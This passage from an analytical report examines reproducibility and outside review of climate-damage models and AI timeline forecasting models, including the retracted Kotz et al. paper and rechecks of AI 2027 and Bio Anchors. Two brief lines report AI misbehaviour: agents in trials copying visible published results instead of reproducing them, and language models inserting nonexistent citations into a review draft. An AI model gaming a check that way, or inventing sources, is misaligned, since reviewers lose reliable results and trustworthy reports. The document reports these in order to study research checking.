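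The dispute also concerned a possible bug. One of FUND's equations had the temperature at which crops do best in its denominator, and a random draw in a Monte Carlo run could bring that denominator close to zero. The estimated damage for that draw would then be enormous, and a few such draws can dominate the average.

Anthoff and Tol disputed the article in a comment in the same journal. In *The Tol controversy*, Ackerman writes that Tol also contacted Ackerman's employers and publishers and accused him of libel. Several prominent economists signed a statement supporting Ackerman, including William Nordhaus, who built one of the other two models. In *Debating climate economics*, a reply to a later critique by Ackerman and his co-author, Tol argued that their concerns were not new and that they were repeating old mistakes. But he ended with a few improvements to FUND that their critique had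 prompted.

Anyone with the code could have resolved the question about the bug with less dispute by recording the denominator in every draw, recalculating the average without the extreme cases and publishing both figures.

### From three models to one open framework

The US government later asked the National Academies how to improve its estimates. *FUND model*, a set of slides by Anthoff on the Academies' website, lists some of the questions under discussion, such as whether to model each kind of damage separately or use one equation for the total.

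In 2017 the Academies' committee recommended replacing the three models with a single framework of four modules: population and economic growth, climate, damages, and discounting (how much less a future loss counts than a present one). Specialists could then review and replace each module separately. The committee also wanted documented code, explicit statements of uncertainty and an update about every five years.

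In 2022 Kevin Rennert, Anthoff and colleagues published GIVE, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator, which follows this design. They released it as open-source software, with the code to reproduce their paper. Their main estimate was $185 per tonne, compared with the government's $51 at the time. The modular design helps readers see why the figures differ. GIVE's estimate is $80 with a discount rate of 3% and $185 with the team's preferred rate of 2%. More than three quarters of the increase over the government's figure therefore came from the choice of discount rate, which determines how much weight future damages receive.

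Farming accounts for about $84 of the $185, whereas FUND had projected a net benefit from farming. Ackerman and Munitz had singled out this part of FUND, but GIVE's figure comes from newer crop research and does not settle whether FUND had a bug.

### A 19% loss by 2049

In *The economic commitment of climate change*, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) used records of weather and economic output from more than 1,600 regions over about 40 years to estimate how changes in temperature and rainfall affect growth. They then applied these estimates to projections from 21 CMIP6 models.

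Estimates of this kind depend heavily on how long the effect of a hot year lasts. If output recovers the next year, the damage is small. If growth stays lower for good, it is enormous. Kotz and colleagues tried to measure this by relating each year's growth to changes in the weather over the previous decade. For temperature alone, and leaving out other terms, their equation has this form:

growth in year t = a₀ × ΔTₜ + a₁ × ΔTₜ₋₁ + … + a₁₀ × ΔTₜ₋₁₀

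ΔT is the change in temperature from one year to the next, and the coefficients a₀ to a₁₀ are estimated from the data. A permanent rise of one degree affects growth in that year and each of the next ten, so the total effect on income is the sum of the coefficients.

"The economic commitment of climate change" concluded that by 2049 average income would be 19% lower (likely range 11–29%) than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. The projected loss was $38 trillion a year, about six times the paper's estimated cost of limiting warming to 2 °C. Under high emissions, the projected income loss reached about 62% by 2100, roughly three times most earlier estimates.

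The retracted paper was the second most cited climate paper in the media in 2024, and the World Bank and the US government used its analysis, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that a network of central banks had just used the paper to update its climate scenarios.

### One country removed

The size of the projected loss made Solomon Hsiang suspicious. He told AFP that most people already think of 20% as a very big number for 2100. In *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) reran the analysis many times, leaving out a different country each time. Leaving out Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19% to 6% by 2050 and from 62% to 23% by 2100. Leaving out any other country barely changed the projection.

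In the data, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by almost 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. The World Bank's figures for national growth stay between −0.2% and 7.7% over the past 40 years.

A small country could affect the result this much because a standard regression squares each error. A 90-point error counts 900 times as much as a 3-point one, so the coefficients will shift a lot to reduce it. The equation included ten years of past weather, so it had many coefficients that could shift.

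The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where Kotz and colleagues work, traced the collapse to a currency conversion. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 came from UN reports and had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency, and the economy appeared to collapse where the two sources met. PIK's explanation does not cover the jump in 2010.

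### Twenty regions that move together

A week after that critique, Nature published another in *Matters Arising*. Schötz (2025) accepted the economic data but objected to the uncertainty ranges. Kotz and colleagues had split each country into an average of about 20 regions and treated them as independent, but regions of the same country share booms and recessions. Schötz found an average correlation of 0.65 between them, even after accounting for everything in the equation. By the formula given above for climate models, 20 regions with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

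Schötz recalculated the uncertainty with methods that Kotz and colleagues had already used, but grouped the data to allow for correlation between regions of the same country. This made the uncertainty ranges much wider. Damages under high and low emissions, which became distinguishable in 2049 in the original paper, did not become distinguishable before 2100 in Schötz's version. The coefficients for average temperature, the paper's most important variable, were no longer statistically significant.

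This criticism concerns the evidence in one paper. Schötz, who also works at PIK, opens the article by noting that climate change poses substantial risks to the economy.

### The revision and the retraction

On 6 August 2025, the day the first critique appeared, Kotz and colleagues posted a revised version. They corrected the Uzbek data and removed growth rates that spanned two data sources. They also added a term for long-run trends unrelated to climate and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart.

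| Version | Income loss by about 2050 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 11–29% |
| Original method without Uzbekistan | 6% | – |
| Revised data and method | 17% | 6–31% |

Leonie Wenz, one of the authors, said the paper's main conclusions held. Hsiang objected that the authors had changed the method as well as the data: "Science doesn’t work by changing the setup of an experiment". PIK answers that each change responded to a point in the critiques.

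The objection has some force. PIK gives a single before-and-after figure, 18.8% to 17.4%, for the corrected data and new controls combined, so it doesn't show how much the data correction alone would have changed the estimate. PIK also reports that removing Uzbekistan from the revised analysis leaves the estimate within the main uncertainty range. If that range is 6–31%, the test is easy to pass, because even the 6% estimate that prompted the criticism would be at its lower bound.

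Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved his objection either, because regions in the same economy move together however far apart they are. The authors replied that correlations weakened with distance. Schötz's published figures support him. In the original model, the correlation between regions of the same country was 0.65 for those less than 1,000 km apart and 0.66 for those farther apart.

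Nature retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2025) say in *Retraction Note* that the changes were too substantial for a correction, and they thank their four critics by name. They also lower, from 99% to 90%, the probability that damages under different emission scenarios diverge by 2050. They planned to submit the revised paper for peer review.

### What the reviewers had and what the critics did

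The paper spent 13 months in peer review. Nature published the reviewers' reports, so outsiders can see that one anonymous reviewer found the argument "fairly convincing" but had "a hard time in believing the results", which seemed too large. The reviewer approved the paper after an exchange with the authors.

The authors had also run many robustness tests, which covered the number of years of past weather to include, overfitting, and correlation between the climate variables. They tested the statistical method but assumed the economic data were correct. Rerunning the analysis with one country left out each time would have taken only about 80 runs, and a list of the largest growth rates would have had Uzbekistan near the top.

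The critics could do this because Kotz and colleagues had put their data and code in a public archive, with instructions. Schötz used the same files and published his own code. If Kotz and colleagues had released only their averages, the critics could have said that 62% looked too high but could not have found the reason. In the archive, *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2024) contains the files from before the critiques, and a separate version from August 2025 contains the corrected ones. Kotz and colleagues also posted *Author correction of "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025), which marks the changes to the text in blue.

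The correction was slow despite the openness. The first critique came out almost 16 months after the paper, and the retraction followed nearly four months later. Banks and governments used the estimate in the meantime. Another critic, Hopper, told AEI, a US think tank, that he had sent his findings to the lead author and to Nature's editors and had offered to submit a formal comment.

Authors sometimes find such errors themselves. In September 2026, Nature retracted a paper that estimated that a thirstier atmosphere, which draws more water from soil and rivers, had made droughts about 40% more severe. The authors had discovered a mistake in their code 15 months after publication, according to Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors* (2026).

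## How open the AI models are and how often rechecking changed them

Critics could trace the faulty Uzbek figures because the climate economists had published their data and code. Most well-known AI timeline models are open enough for the same kind of check, though none does well on all eight questions. A dash in the table below means there is no known public answer. The table includes METR's trend, which is not itself a forecast, because other people extrapolate it.

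| Model | Public code | Last known run | Sourced parameters | Fixed version | Text agrees with code and results | Ranges on decisive inputs | Review before release | Date after reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | Yes | Spreadsheet opens, notebooks untested | Yes, judgements labelled | No | No mismatch reported | Only on the requirement | Advisers, an economist | 40 years later |
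| Roodman (2020) | Yes, needs Stata | 2021 | Yes, fitted to data | Yes | One wrong probability | Yes, but not on the equation | – | 39 years later |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Yes | Website, 2025 | Yes, with reasons | No | Several discrepancies | Yes | Outside referees | 5 years later, 10 years earlier |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Yes | Notebook, 2024 | Two from a staff poll | Dated change log | Description outdated | Yes | Little fact-checking | 10 years earlier |
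| GATE (2025) | Website | – | Requirement judged | – | – | – | – | None published |
| METR trend (2025) | Yes, most tasks private | 2026 | Many task lengths estimated | Yes | Fitting mistake, since corrected | Not on task lengths | – | Within 5 months |
| AI 2027 simulation (2025) | Yes, except for one graph | 2025 | Mostly forecasters' judgements | Start date may follow the clock | A bug and an unused fit | Not on the 10% reduction | "Hundreds" of readers | 27 months later |
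| AI Futures Model (2025) | Website and equations | 2026 | Judged, some evidence redacted | Saved settings | No mismatch reported | Yes | – | None published |
| Kwa (2026) | Yes | – | "Educated guesses" | – | Two different medians | Not on software growth | Discussed with Lifland | None published |

Seven of the nine models have code that anyone can download, but fewer have fixed versions. Cotra's documents and Davidson's code have no version numbers, so two people who quote "the model" may have used different versions.

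Six of the write-ups have at least one known discrepancy, either with the code or between two parts of the text. Nobody appears to have checked the other three line by line, so the lack of reported discrepancies is weak evidence that they have none. The review column lists advisers, referees and readers, but none of them is known to have inspected the code before release.

### Six changes in nine reanalyses

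The number of reanalyses that changed a conclusion depends on the rule for counting them. The list below includes a reanalysis if someone who did not build the model replaced part of it with an alternative that they or others had proposed, and published the result. A reanalysis counts as changing a conclusion if the model's central date moved by two years or more, or if the model's authors withdrew a main claim. The list excludes tests that vary an input only to see how much it matters, authors' updates to their own models, and new models such as Kwa's.

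The fifth column divides the new waiting time by the old one, with both counted from the model's publication.

| Model | Who rechecked it | Before | After | Ratio of waits | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | About 2090 | 2.3 | Judged parameters |
| Roodman | Davidson | 2043 | 2082 | 2.7 | Structure |
| Full Takeoff Model | A reviewer of Davidson's report | 2040 | 2045 | 1.3 | Judged parameter |
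| Full Takeoff Model | Croxton | 2040 | 2030 | 0.4 | Outdated data, judged parameter |
| Direct Approach | Convergence Analysis | 2054 | 2044 | 0.7 | Coding error in a borrowed formula |
| AI 2027 simulation | Johnson and titotal | August 2027 | November 2029 | 2.0 | Structure, coding error |
| Full Takeoff Model | A critic of the automation curve | – | No new date | – | Structure |
| METR trend | ErnestScribbler | – | Within 5 months | – | Data |
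| METR trend | Nguyen and Fithian | – | No new date | – | Structure |

Six of the nine rechecks moved the forecast date by at least two years, four later and two earlier. None led the forecasters to withdraw a main claim, though those behind AI 2027 dropped a supporting argument.

The total depends on the threshold. With a three-year threshold, the AI 2027 simulation no longer counts, and with a ten-year threshold only four cases remain. AI 2027 qualifies only because Johnson's and titotal's corrections are combined in one row. Separately, they account for 18 and nine months. The AI Futures Project says the combined figure includes a relatively small effect from fixes it thought of itself, so the outsiders' share may be very close to two years.

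The corrections nearly doubled the wait for a superhuman coder, from 28 months to 55. That is a larger proportional change than the ten-year shift in the Direct Approach, which shortened its wait by only a third, but counting in years also makes it look minor.

Croxton's shift counts as ten years because it is measured from the model's best-guess run. It would be 13 or 15 years if measured from one of the two published medians.

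### What caused the shifts

Parameters set by judgment caused the largest shift in the list and contributed to two others. The superforecasters assumed slower growth in spending and a slower fall in chip prices, which moved the Bio Anchors forecast 40 years later. A much harsher penalty for parallel research moved the Full Takeoff Model's forecast five years later. Croxton's lower training requirement moved the same model's forecast six to eight years earlier, depending on the order in which he applied his changes.

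Changing the models' structure moved their predicted dates later. Davidson's variant of Roodman's equation starts from the economy's actual growth rate, and its date is 39 years later than the original's. In the AI 2027 simulation, adding diminishing returns accounted for 13 of the 18 months of delay that came from Johnson's criticisms.

The rest of Croxton's shift, three to six years earlier, comes from new data on compute and algorithms, though he also set aside Davidson's cautious estimate of algorithmic progress when he used the data. Uncertainty about human completion times in METR's data makes a forecast earlier or later by months at most.

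The coding error in AI 2027 made its date nine months too early. The Direct Approach's date was ten years too late because of some rounding and a coding error by another team that stopped the Chinchilla fit too early.

Mismatches between text and code are common in the first table, but they did not change any of the dates in the list. They misled readers about where a number came from. For example, the AI 2027 write-up described a curve fit that the simulation never used.

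The people responsible accepted that they had made a mistake in only two of the six changes: the Chinchilla fit, and the bug and missing diminishing returns in AI 2027. The other four changes replaced one defensible choice or forecast with another. The fact that two thirds of reanalyses changed the conclusion therefore mostly reflects how much these models depend on their inputs, and much less how often the modelers made errors.

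### Why this is not a rate for the field

People check models that are famous and easy to run. Three of the nine reanalyses concern the Full Takeoff Model, which has a website where anyone can change the inputs. The AI Futures Project paid for corrections. GATE also has a website but no published reanalysis, which could mean either that the model is sound or that nobody has tried very hard to find errors in it.

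Someone who reruns a model and gets the published date also has little reason to write about it. Other checks end in a comment thread. The AI Futures Project recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo looked into a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and found that its median estimate of the compute needed to run transformative AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. Kokotajlo objected in the comments, and the two had a friendly exchange. The project mentions no recalculated date, so the list omits this case.

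The entries are not independent either. According to the AI Futures Project, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE use the same method as Bio Anchors to set the training requirement, so one doubtful assumption can affect all three models. The milestones also range from automated coding to infinite economic output, so a two-year shift in one milestone's date is not equivalent to a two-year shift in another's.

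Calculating how often rechecking changed the models would require a list of all published timeline models and who had tried to check each one. Nobody appears to have compiled such a list. The closest is a 2023 review in which Epoch AI compared quantitative models with forecasts based on expert judgement. Its team rated Bio Anchors the most compelling of the models that reason from the causes of AI progress, but that rating covers the arguments, not how many outsiders had tested them.

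The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues found no systematic outside testing, but it was not an exhaustive survey either. Language models wrote most of its first draft, which researchers then checked and revised. The review is therefore better evidence that the gap is widely recognised than that nobody has done such testing.

### Thirty highly cited AI papers

One study of AI research more broadly does use a defined sample. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight of the 30 because repeating them would have required new data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22, without contacting the original authors.

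| What the paper shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

They reproduced 11 of the 22 at least in part, which gives the headline figure of 50%. If the eight excluded papers count as failures, the figure falls to 37%.

Their standard for success was lenient. They counted a paper as fully reproduced if every experiment they completed agreed with the original, even if they left others undone. One paper passed after they repeated only one of its ten experiments. Of the six papers that passed, only one had all its experiments repeated, and it contained a single experiment.

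The success rate was 86% for papers with code and data and 33% for papers with data alone. The samples are tiny, and the 95% intervals (49–97% and 15–58%) overlap. If sharing code made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Applying the rates of 86% and 33%, they estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They did not try to reproduce the papers themselves, so the estimate depends on the 22 attempts behind those rates.

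The 50% figure and the six out of nine above measure different things. Gundersen and colleagues tested whether a result could be obtained again, so a high rate is good. Most of the timeline reanalyses changed something first, so even a model that runs perfectly can give a very different date.

Some of these details also apply to timeline models. Poorly documented or partly missing code did not prevent reproduction as long as the authors had shared some of it, which fits the experience with the Full Takeoff Model's untidy code. Problems with data were worse. In five cases the online dataset did not match the one in the paper, and none of those five papers was reproduced. That is a reason to record which version of METR's results a timeline forecast uses.

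Checks also succeed more often when the original authors help. Gundersen and colleagues cite Raff's earlier study of 255 machine learning papers, in which his success rate rose from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted the authors. Several people who checked timeline models had such help. For example, Croxton talked to Davidson, and Lifland read titotal's draft. Someone without those contacts might have got less far with the same files.

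### Openness and accuracy

A public model should become more accurate if outsiders find its errors, its authors fix them, and the fixes move the predicted date closer to the truth. Outsiders have often found errors. By 2022, for example, critics had noticed that the estimate of algorithmic progress in Bio Anchors was weak, helped by Cotra's own note about how little research lay behind it.

As far as the public record shows, AI 2027 is the only one of the six cases above in which the model's authors put the outsiders' changes into their own program. The Direct Approach page, for example, still has the old Chinchilla exponents.

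No one knows yet whether the changes improved the dates, because none of the milestones has arrived. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The signs so far are mixed. Croxton's rerun moved the Full Takeoff Model towards dates that most forecasters now find plausible, while the Forecasting Research Institute's rerun moved Bio Anchors away from them. Anyone could download the Bio Anchors spreadsheet, but two careful users got dates sixty years apart. Kokotajlo had filled it in years before the Institute did and got about 2030.

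Corrections to AI 2027's program moved its date for a superhuman coder to late 2029. A year later, however, the project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced system, in 2027. If they are right, the faulty program's date was closer than the corrected one, but only by luck.

Much simpler calculations may also predict better than elaborate ones. According to the AI Futures Project, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used estimates of the brain's operations per second around 2000 to predict artificial general intelligence in the late 2020s. Cotra's far better documented model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. One good date is weak evidence for the simpler method, though, because Hans Moravec used the same brain-based approach in 1988 to predict 2010 and later changed the date to 2040.

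Nearly all the well-known models are open to some degree, so nobody can compare their record with that of closed ones.

The evidence that openness exposes errors is much stronger. The AI 2027 project provides a nearly controlled comparison, because its simulation was public but the code for its publicised graph was private. titotal noticed odd results from both, but could find the equation responsible only in the public simulation.

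## Which review practices could transfer to AI timeline models

In a review published by RAND in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues contrast AI forecasting with climate modelling. Large expert communities have developed climate models over decades, while small teams build the influential timeline models and get no systematic outside review. Sarma and colleagues propose independent replication of Bio Anchors and similar models, rival models with different structures, and a shared record of every model's assumptions. They also want "red teams" to look for scenarios in which a forecast fails.

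The language models that drafted most of the review cited some nonexistent papers, and the human authors had to correct the citations. Sarma and colleagues thank Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the modellers whose work they want tested, for feedback. There is nothing improper about this, but it shows how few people are qualified to do the testing.

Epidemiology and climate science offer more specific practices. The known errors in AI timeline models give a rough idea of what each practice would have caught.

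### Certified reruns and checklists

For a certified rerun of the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson would have to supply a numbered release, the exact inputs and a list of results to reproduce. A volunteer would then run the program and publish the output, as CODECHECK's volunteers do. The rerun would probably have settled whether the median date was 2043 or 2045. A rerun of every published graph would also have revealed that the simulation had not produced the curve on the AI 2027 website, because the volunteer would have asked for the curve's code.

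The same volunteer would have missed the interpolation bug in the AI 2027 simulation. But a rerun usually takes a person only a few hours, so it is worth doing even if it catches only mismatches.

A reporting checklist like EPIFORGE would have required the AI 2027 forecasters to state which inputs came from data and which were their own estimates, and to list the fitted curves the program used. Readers would then have known that the simulation did not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. If the checklist had also required every equation, a reader might have found the interpolation bug by comparing the formula Lifland intended with the code.

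A modeller can complete a checklist honestly and still be wrong. Cotra's candid note on algorithmic progress would satisfy any reporting rule, but her estimate was too low.

### Shared experiments

In an intercomparison of the Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model, each team would run its model on the same inputs and publish the same set of yearly outputs. The teams would first have to agree on outputs that all three models can produce, because the AI Futures Model covers coding and research while GATE covers tasks across the economy.

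Modellers could double research effort overnight in each model and hold everything else fixed, much as climate modellers abruptly quadruple carbon dioxide. Software progress would have permanently doubled in speed in the original AI 2027 simulation, while in the Full Takeoff Model it would have sped up by 62% at first and then slowed as further improvements became harder to find. Comparing the two would have shown that the AI 2027 simulation lacked diminishing returns, an omission that made its main forecast 13 months too early.

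Shared experiments can't reveal an error in the shared inputs. If the organisers had given every team the faulty 2022 Chinchilla coefficients, all the results would have been wrong in the same direction. Bio Anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE also share a method for estimating training requirements. If three models' errors had a correlation of 0.7 (an illustrative figure), the formula for correlated climate models would count them as only 1.25 independent models. This is a good argument for RAND's proposal to fund rival models, provided the new teams don't borrow their inputs from the existing teams.

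### Scored predictions

Nobody can score a predicted date for a milestone that hasn't happened yet, but modellers can publish their model's implications for the next year and check them against the outcome. Roodman's equation would have failed this test quickly, because the growth rate it implied for 2019 was about twice the recent average.

Scoring the AI Futures Model would mean publishing a dated file with every update, giving probability ranges for time horizons, revenue and the speedup of AI research over the next six and twelve months. The November speedup tested only one such probability. A series of these files would let outsiders see how often the model had been right.

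Sarma and colleagues want forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. The machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This result is one more reason to doubt the superforecaster inputs that moved the Bio Anchors forecast to 2090.

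Scoring short-term forecasts would not settle whether growth is superexponential. If the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the curve is only 3% above steady 4.5-month doubling after six months and about 20% above it after a year. After two years it is nearly four times as high. Because METR's confidence intervals are wide, a scorer might have to wait most of two years to tell the curves apart.

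### Reviews, bounties and revision logs

If the AI Futures Project had followed the IPCC's procedure, it would have published the comments from its hundreds of early readers, with a reply to each. Outsiders could then have seen whether anyone had examined the simulation. Comments on the text alone would not have exposed the interpolation bug, but a red team assigned to test the simulation might well have found it by running the equation on past years, as titotal did. Modellers would still be free to disagree with published reviews, as Davidson did when an economist disputed his argument from past growth.

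The AI Futures Project has already paid error bounties to Johnson and titotal, though it is unclear whether the money motivated either of them. To run a useful bounty on GATE, Epoch AI would need to release the program as well as the website. Bounties work best for errors that a finder can prove. They would not cover a difference in judgement such as the one between FutureSearch and Lifland, which affected the predicted date far more than the bug did.

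A revision log records what changed, when and why. Epoch AI keeps one for the Direct Approach, though with gaps. A more useful log would also give the number of months each change moved the forecast. When two changes interact, the effect of each depends on which is made first, so the modeller should calculate the effects in both orders and average them. For Croxton's changes to the Full Takeoff Model, this method attributes about 4.5 years to faster growth and seven to the lower training requirement.

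Data that change every few weeks need the same treatment. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed an AI leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026 and identified the saved file by its hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. Zhu also set the pass marks for each hypothesis before the analysis, listed every departure from the plan and reported the two hypotheses that failed. If a timeline team saved METR's results this way, readers could separate the effect of new AI systems from the effect of a revised test. Neither a log nor a saved file would reveal an error that the team had not noticed.

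### Sensitivity auditing

The statistician Andrea Saltelli and colleagues extended sensitivity analysis into sensitivity auditing, which also asks why the modeller framed the problem in a particular way and who gains or loses from that choice. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, set out seven rules, which in plain terms are:

1. Check whether the mathematics is there to impress. Larger models carry more authority and discourage criticism.
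2. Hunt for assumptions, including those the modellers have forgotten they made.
3. Look for uncertainty that somebody has understated or exaggerated.
4. Find the assumptions that matter most before critics do.
5. Make the model open and understandable.
6. "Do the right sums, not just the sums right."
7. Analyse uncertainty and sensitivity thoroughly.

Lo Piano and colleagues use PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, as one example. The organisers report the standard error of each country's score but leave out other sources of error, such as the exclusion of some pupils. Under the sixth rule, Lo Piano and colleagues object that the test treats education only as a means to economic growth, an objection that reviewers would not reach by checking the calculations.

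Under the sixth rule, an auditor of the AI Futures Model would ask who needs a date for an automated coder. A labour ministry planning for job losses probably needs a different milestone. An official deciding whether to slow AI development would want a second forecast that assumes a slowdown, because the current ones assume there won't be one.

An auditor would also record financial links. Epoch AI supplies data for many compute-based models. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for Epoch AI to develop its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's performance. Readers of a forecast built on Epoch AI's compute figures should know about this link, although it does not mean the figures are biased.

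Sensitivity auditing has no pass mark, and two competent auditors could reach different verdicts. Opponents of a model can also misuse the auditing process. Lo Piano and colleagues warn that people sometimes exaggerate uncertainty to defeat a regulator's assessment, and an AI company could use the same tactic against a forecast it disliked.

### Who is responsible for the numbers

British government analysts follow *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), first published in 2015 after an official review of government models. The book divides responsibility among four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. One named person is accountable for each role. Even on a quick job, the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

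The AI Futures Model has analysts but no commissioner or formal assurer. Lifland helps to develop the model, chooses parameters and adjusts the output using his own judgement. A government that wanted to rely on the model would have to act as commissioner and find someone to check it.

The Government Analysis Function also recommends a log of assumptions. Each entry describes an assumption, its effect and its reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who approved it. Such a log might have exposed Lifland's mistaken estimate of the time needed to make a superhuman coder cheap and fast, because an assurer who had to approve the entry might have worked through the reasoning again. Most of the other practices would miss this error.

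The entry for an assumption's effect can mislead if the assurer tests assumptions one at a time. In Bio Anchors, changing the rate of algorithmic progress without also changing Cotra's cap on that progress makes the rate look less important than it is, so the assurer could easily have marked one of the model's weakest numbers as unimportant.

Analysts at the UK's energy department practise reviewing on a model that a colleague has sabotaged. The organiser of a review could also plant errors to estimate how many real ones the reviewers missed. Suppose the organiser plants ten errors in a copy of the AI Futures Model, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine real errors. If the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, the model has about 15 real errors, and the reviewers missed about six.

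### Private evidence and fast-changing forecasts

None of these practices gives outsiders access to an AI company's private records, such as the redacted evidence behind the AI Futures Model's November 2026 revision. But a second reviewer could examine the files METR saw, under the same confidentiality terms, and publish an independent estimate of how much faster Anthropic's research had become. The public would then know whether the two reviewers agreed, but not why. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies use a standard format to record how much of their research AI does, so that they could later share the figures with regulators or trusted evaluators.

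Formal review may also be too slow. The climate damage paper that Nature later retracted spent 13 months in peer review. An equally long review of the AI Futures Model, starting on its release in December 2025, would end in January 2027. By then the team would have revised its forecasts at least three times, and it would be only a month before the median date that the model, filtered to match METR's estimate, now gives for a superhuman AI researcher. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest timelines, most of their proposals would come too late.

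Most checks take much less time than journal review. titotal, working only in spare time, published a detailed critique of the AI 2027 simulation about two months after its release. Many updates also leave most of the model unchanged. The Government Analysis Function advises that checks of a repeated analysis concentrate on version control and on the new data and parameters. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project listed no structural changes, so a reviewer could have checked only a few numbers. The August update changed the program and needed a fuller check.

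When there is no time for adequate checks, the Government Analysis Function asks analysts to say so in a published statement that lists the known limitations. It also asks them to document whether the analysis has a limited lifespan. A timeline team could do both on the day of release. The need to publish quickly is therefore a good reason not to put every update through journal-style review, but it is a weak objection to quick checks followed by a fuller review when the model's structure changes.

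### Can AI agents do the checking?

Checking research by hand takes a lot of people. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brodeur and colleagues' recheck of 110 articles involved 347 researchers. In 2026, several teams tested whether AI agents could do such work instead.

The simplest task is to rerun a paper's released code, which *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines using the CORE-Bench benchmark. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 recent machine learning papers, some with code and some without. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents received the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, but not the original code. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote new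 code to reproduce 20 papers based on a US cancer registry.

| Source | Agents' task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *Life After Benchmark Saturation* | Rerun released code | 100% for the best agent, 97.4% for the next four |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Reproduce a result with code, data and trained networks | 41% of papers |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Reproduce a result with code and data, but train the network | 27% of papers |
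| Salunkhe and colleagues | Reproduce a result without code | 15% of papers |
| Kohler and colleagues | Rewrite the code from a description | Correct sign for 85–91% of coefficients (best three agents) |
| Liu and colleagues | Write code from the paper | 77.4% of 2,190 claims |

Each row gives the best agent's score. The near-perfect scores in the first row come from a benchmark that excludes papers whose results cannot be reproduced, as Salunkhe and colleagues point out. Their own low rates come from tests that did not include the strongest AI systems. They allowed at most 96 hours on a leading chip per paper, which costs $192 at the rate they used.

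None of these studies included an AI timeline model, but most timeline models should be easier to rerun than a machine learning paper. titotal's critique covered about 300 lines of code, while the original programs in Kohler and colleagues' sample averaged about 5,600. A timeline simulation also doesn't require training a neural network. Rerunning a model probably takes little work now if everything it needs has been released. Missing material is still a problem for both agents and people. Unavailable or changed data caused about 60% of the failures in Liu and colleagues' study.

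Agents could also test whether a write-up is complete. Kohler and colleagues traced most errors to papers that did not describe their methods fully. If several agents had rebuilt the AI 2027 simulation from its text, some would probably have used the intended interpolation formula and others the faulty one. Their dates would have differed by months, and someone could have traced the difference to one ambiguous sentence. Whoever runs the test would have to hide the published dates, because in Kohler and colleagues' early trials, agents that could see the original results often copied them. Even then, an agent may know the dates of a forecast as famous as AI 2027 from its training.

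Agents are less reliable when they look for weaknesses in an analysis. Liu and colleagues' system tried alternative methods and flagged 55 of 579 reproduced findings as possibly fragile. Experts examined ten of these flags, rejected nine and thought one needed further review. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents reproduced the main results almost exactly and then tested other reasonable choices. Checks of the agents' work across ten assessments found 41 major problems and five serious enough to stop the analysis until someone resolved them.

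Using AI agents to review timeline models also creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that make the strongest agents are the ones whose progress the models forecast. A reviewer could reduce the risk by using agents from several companies and publishing their code. People would still have to decide which of the agents' objections were sound, and few people know timeline models well enough to do that.
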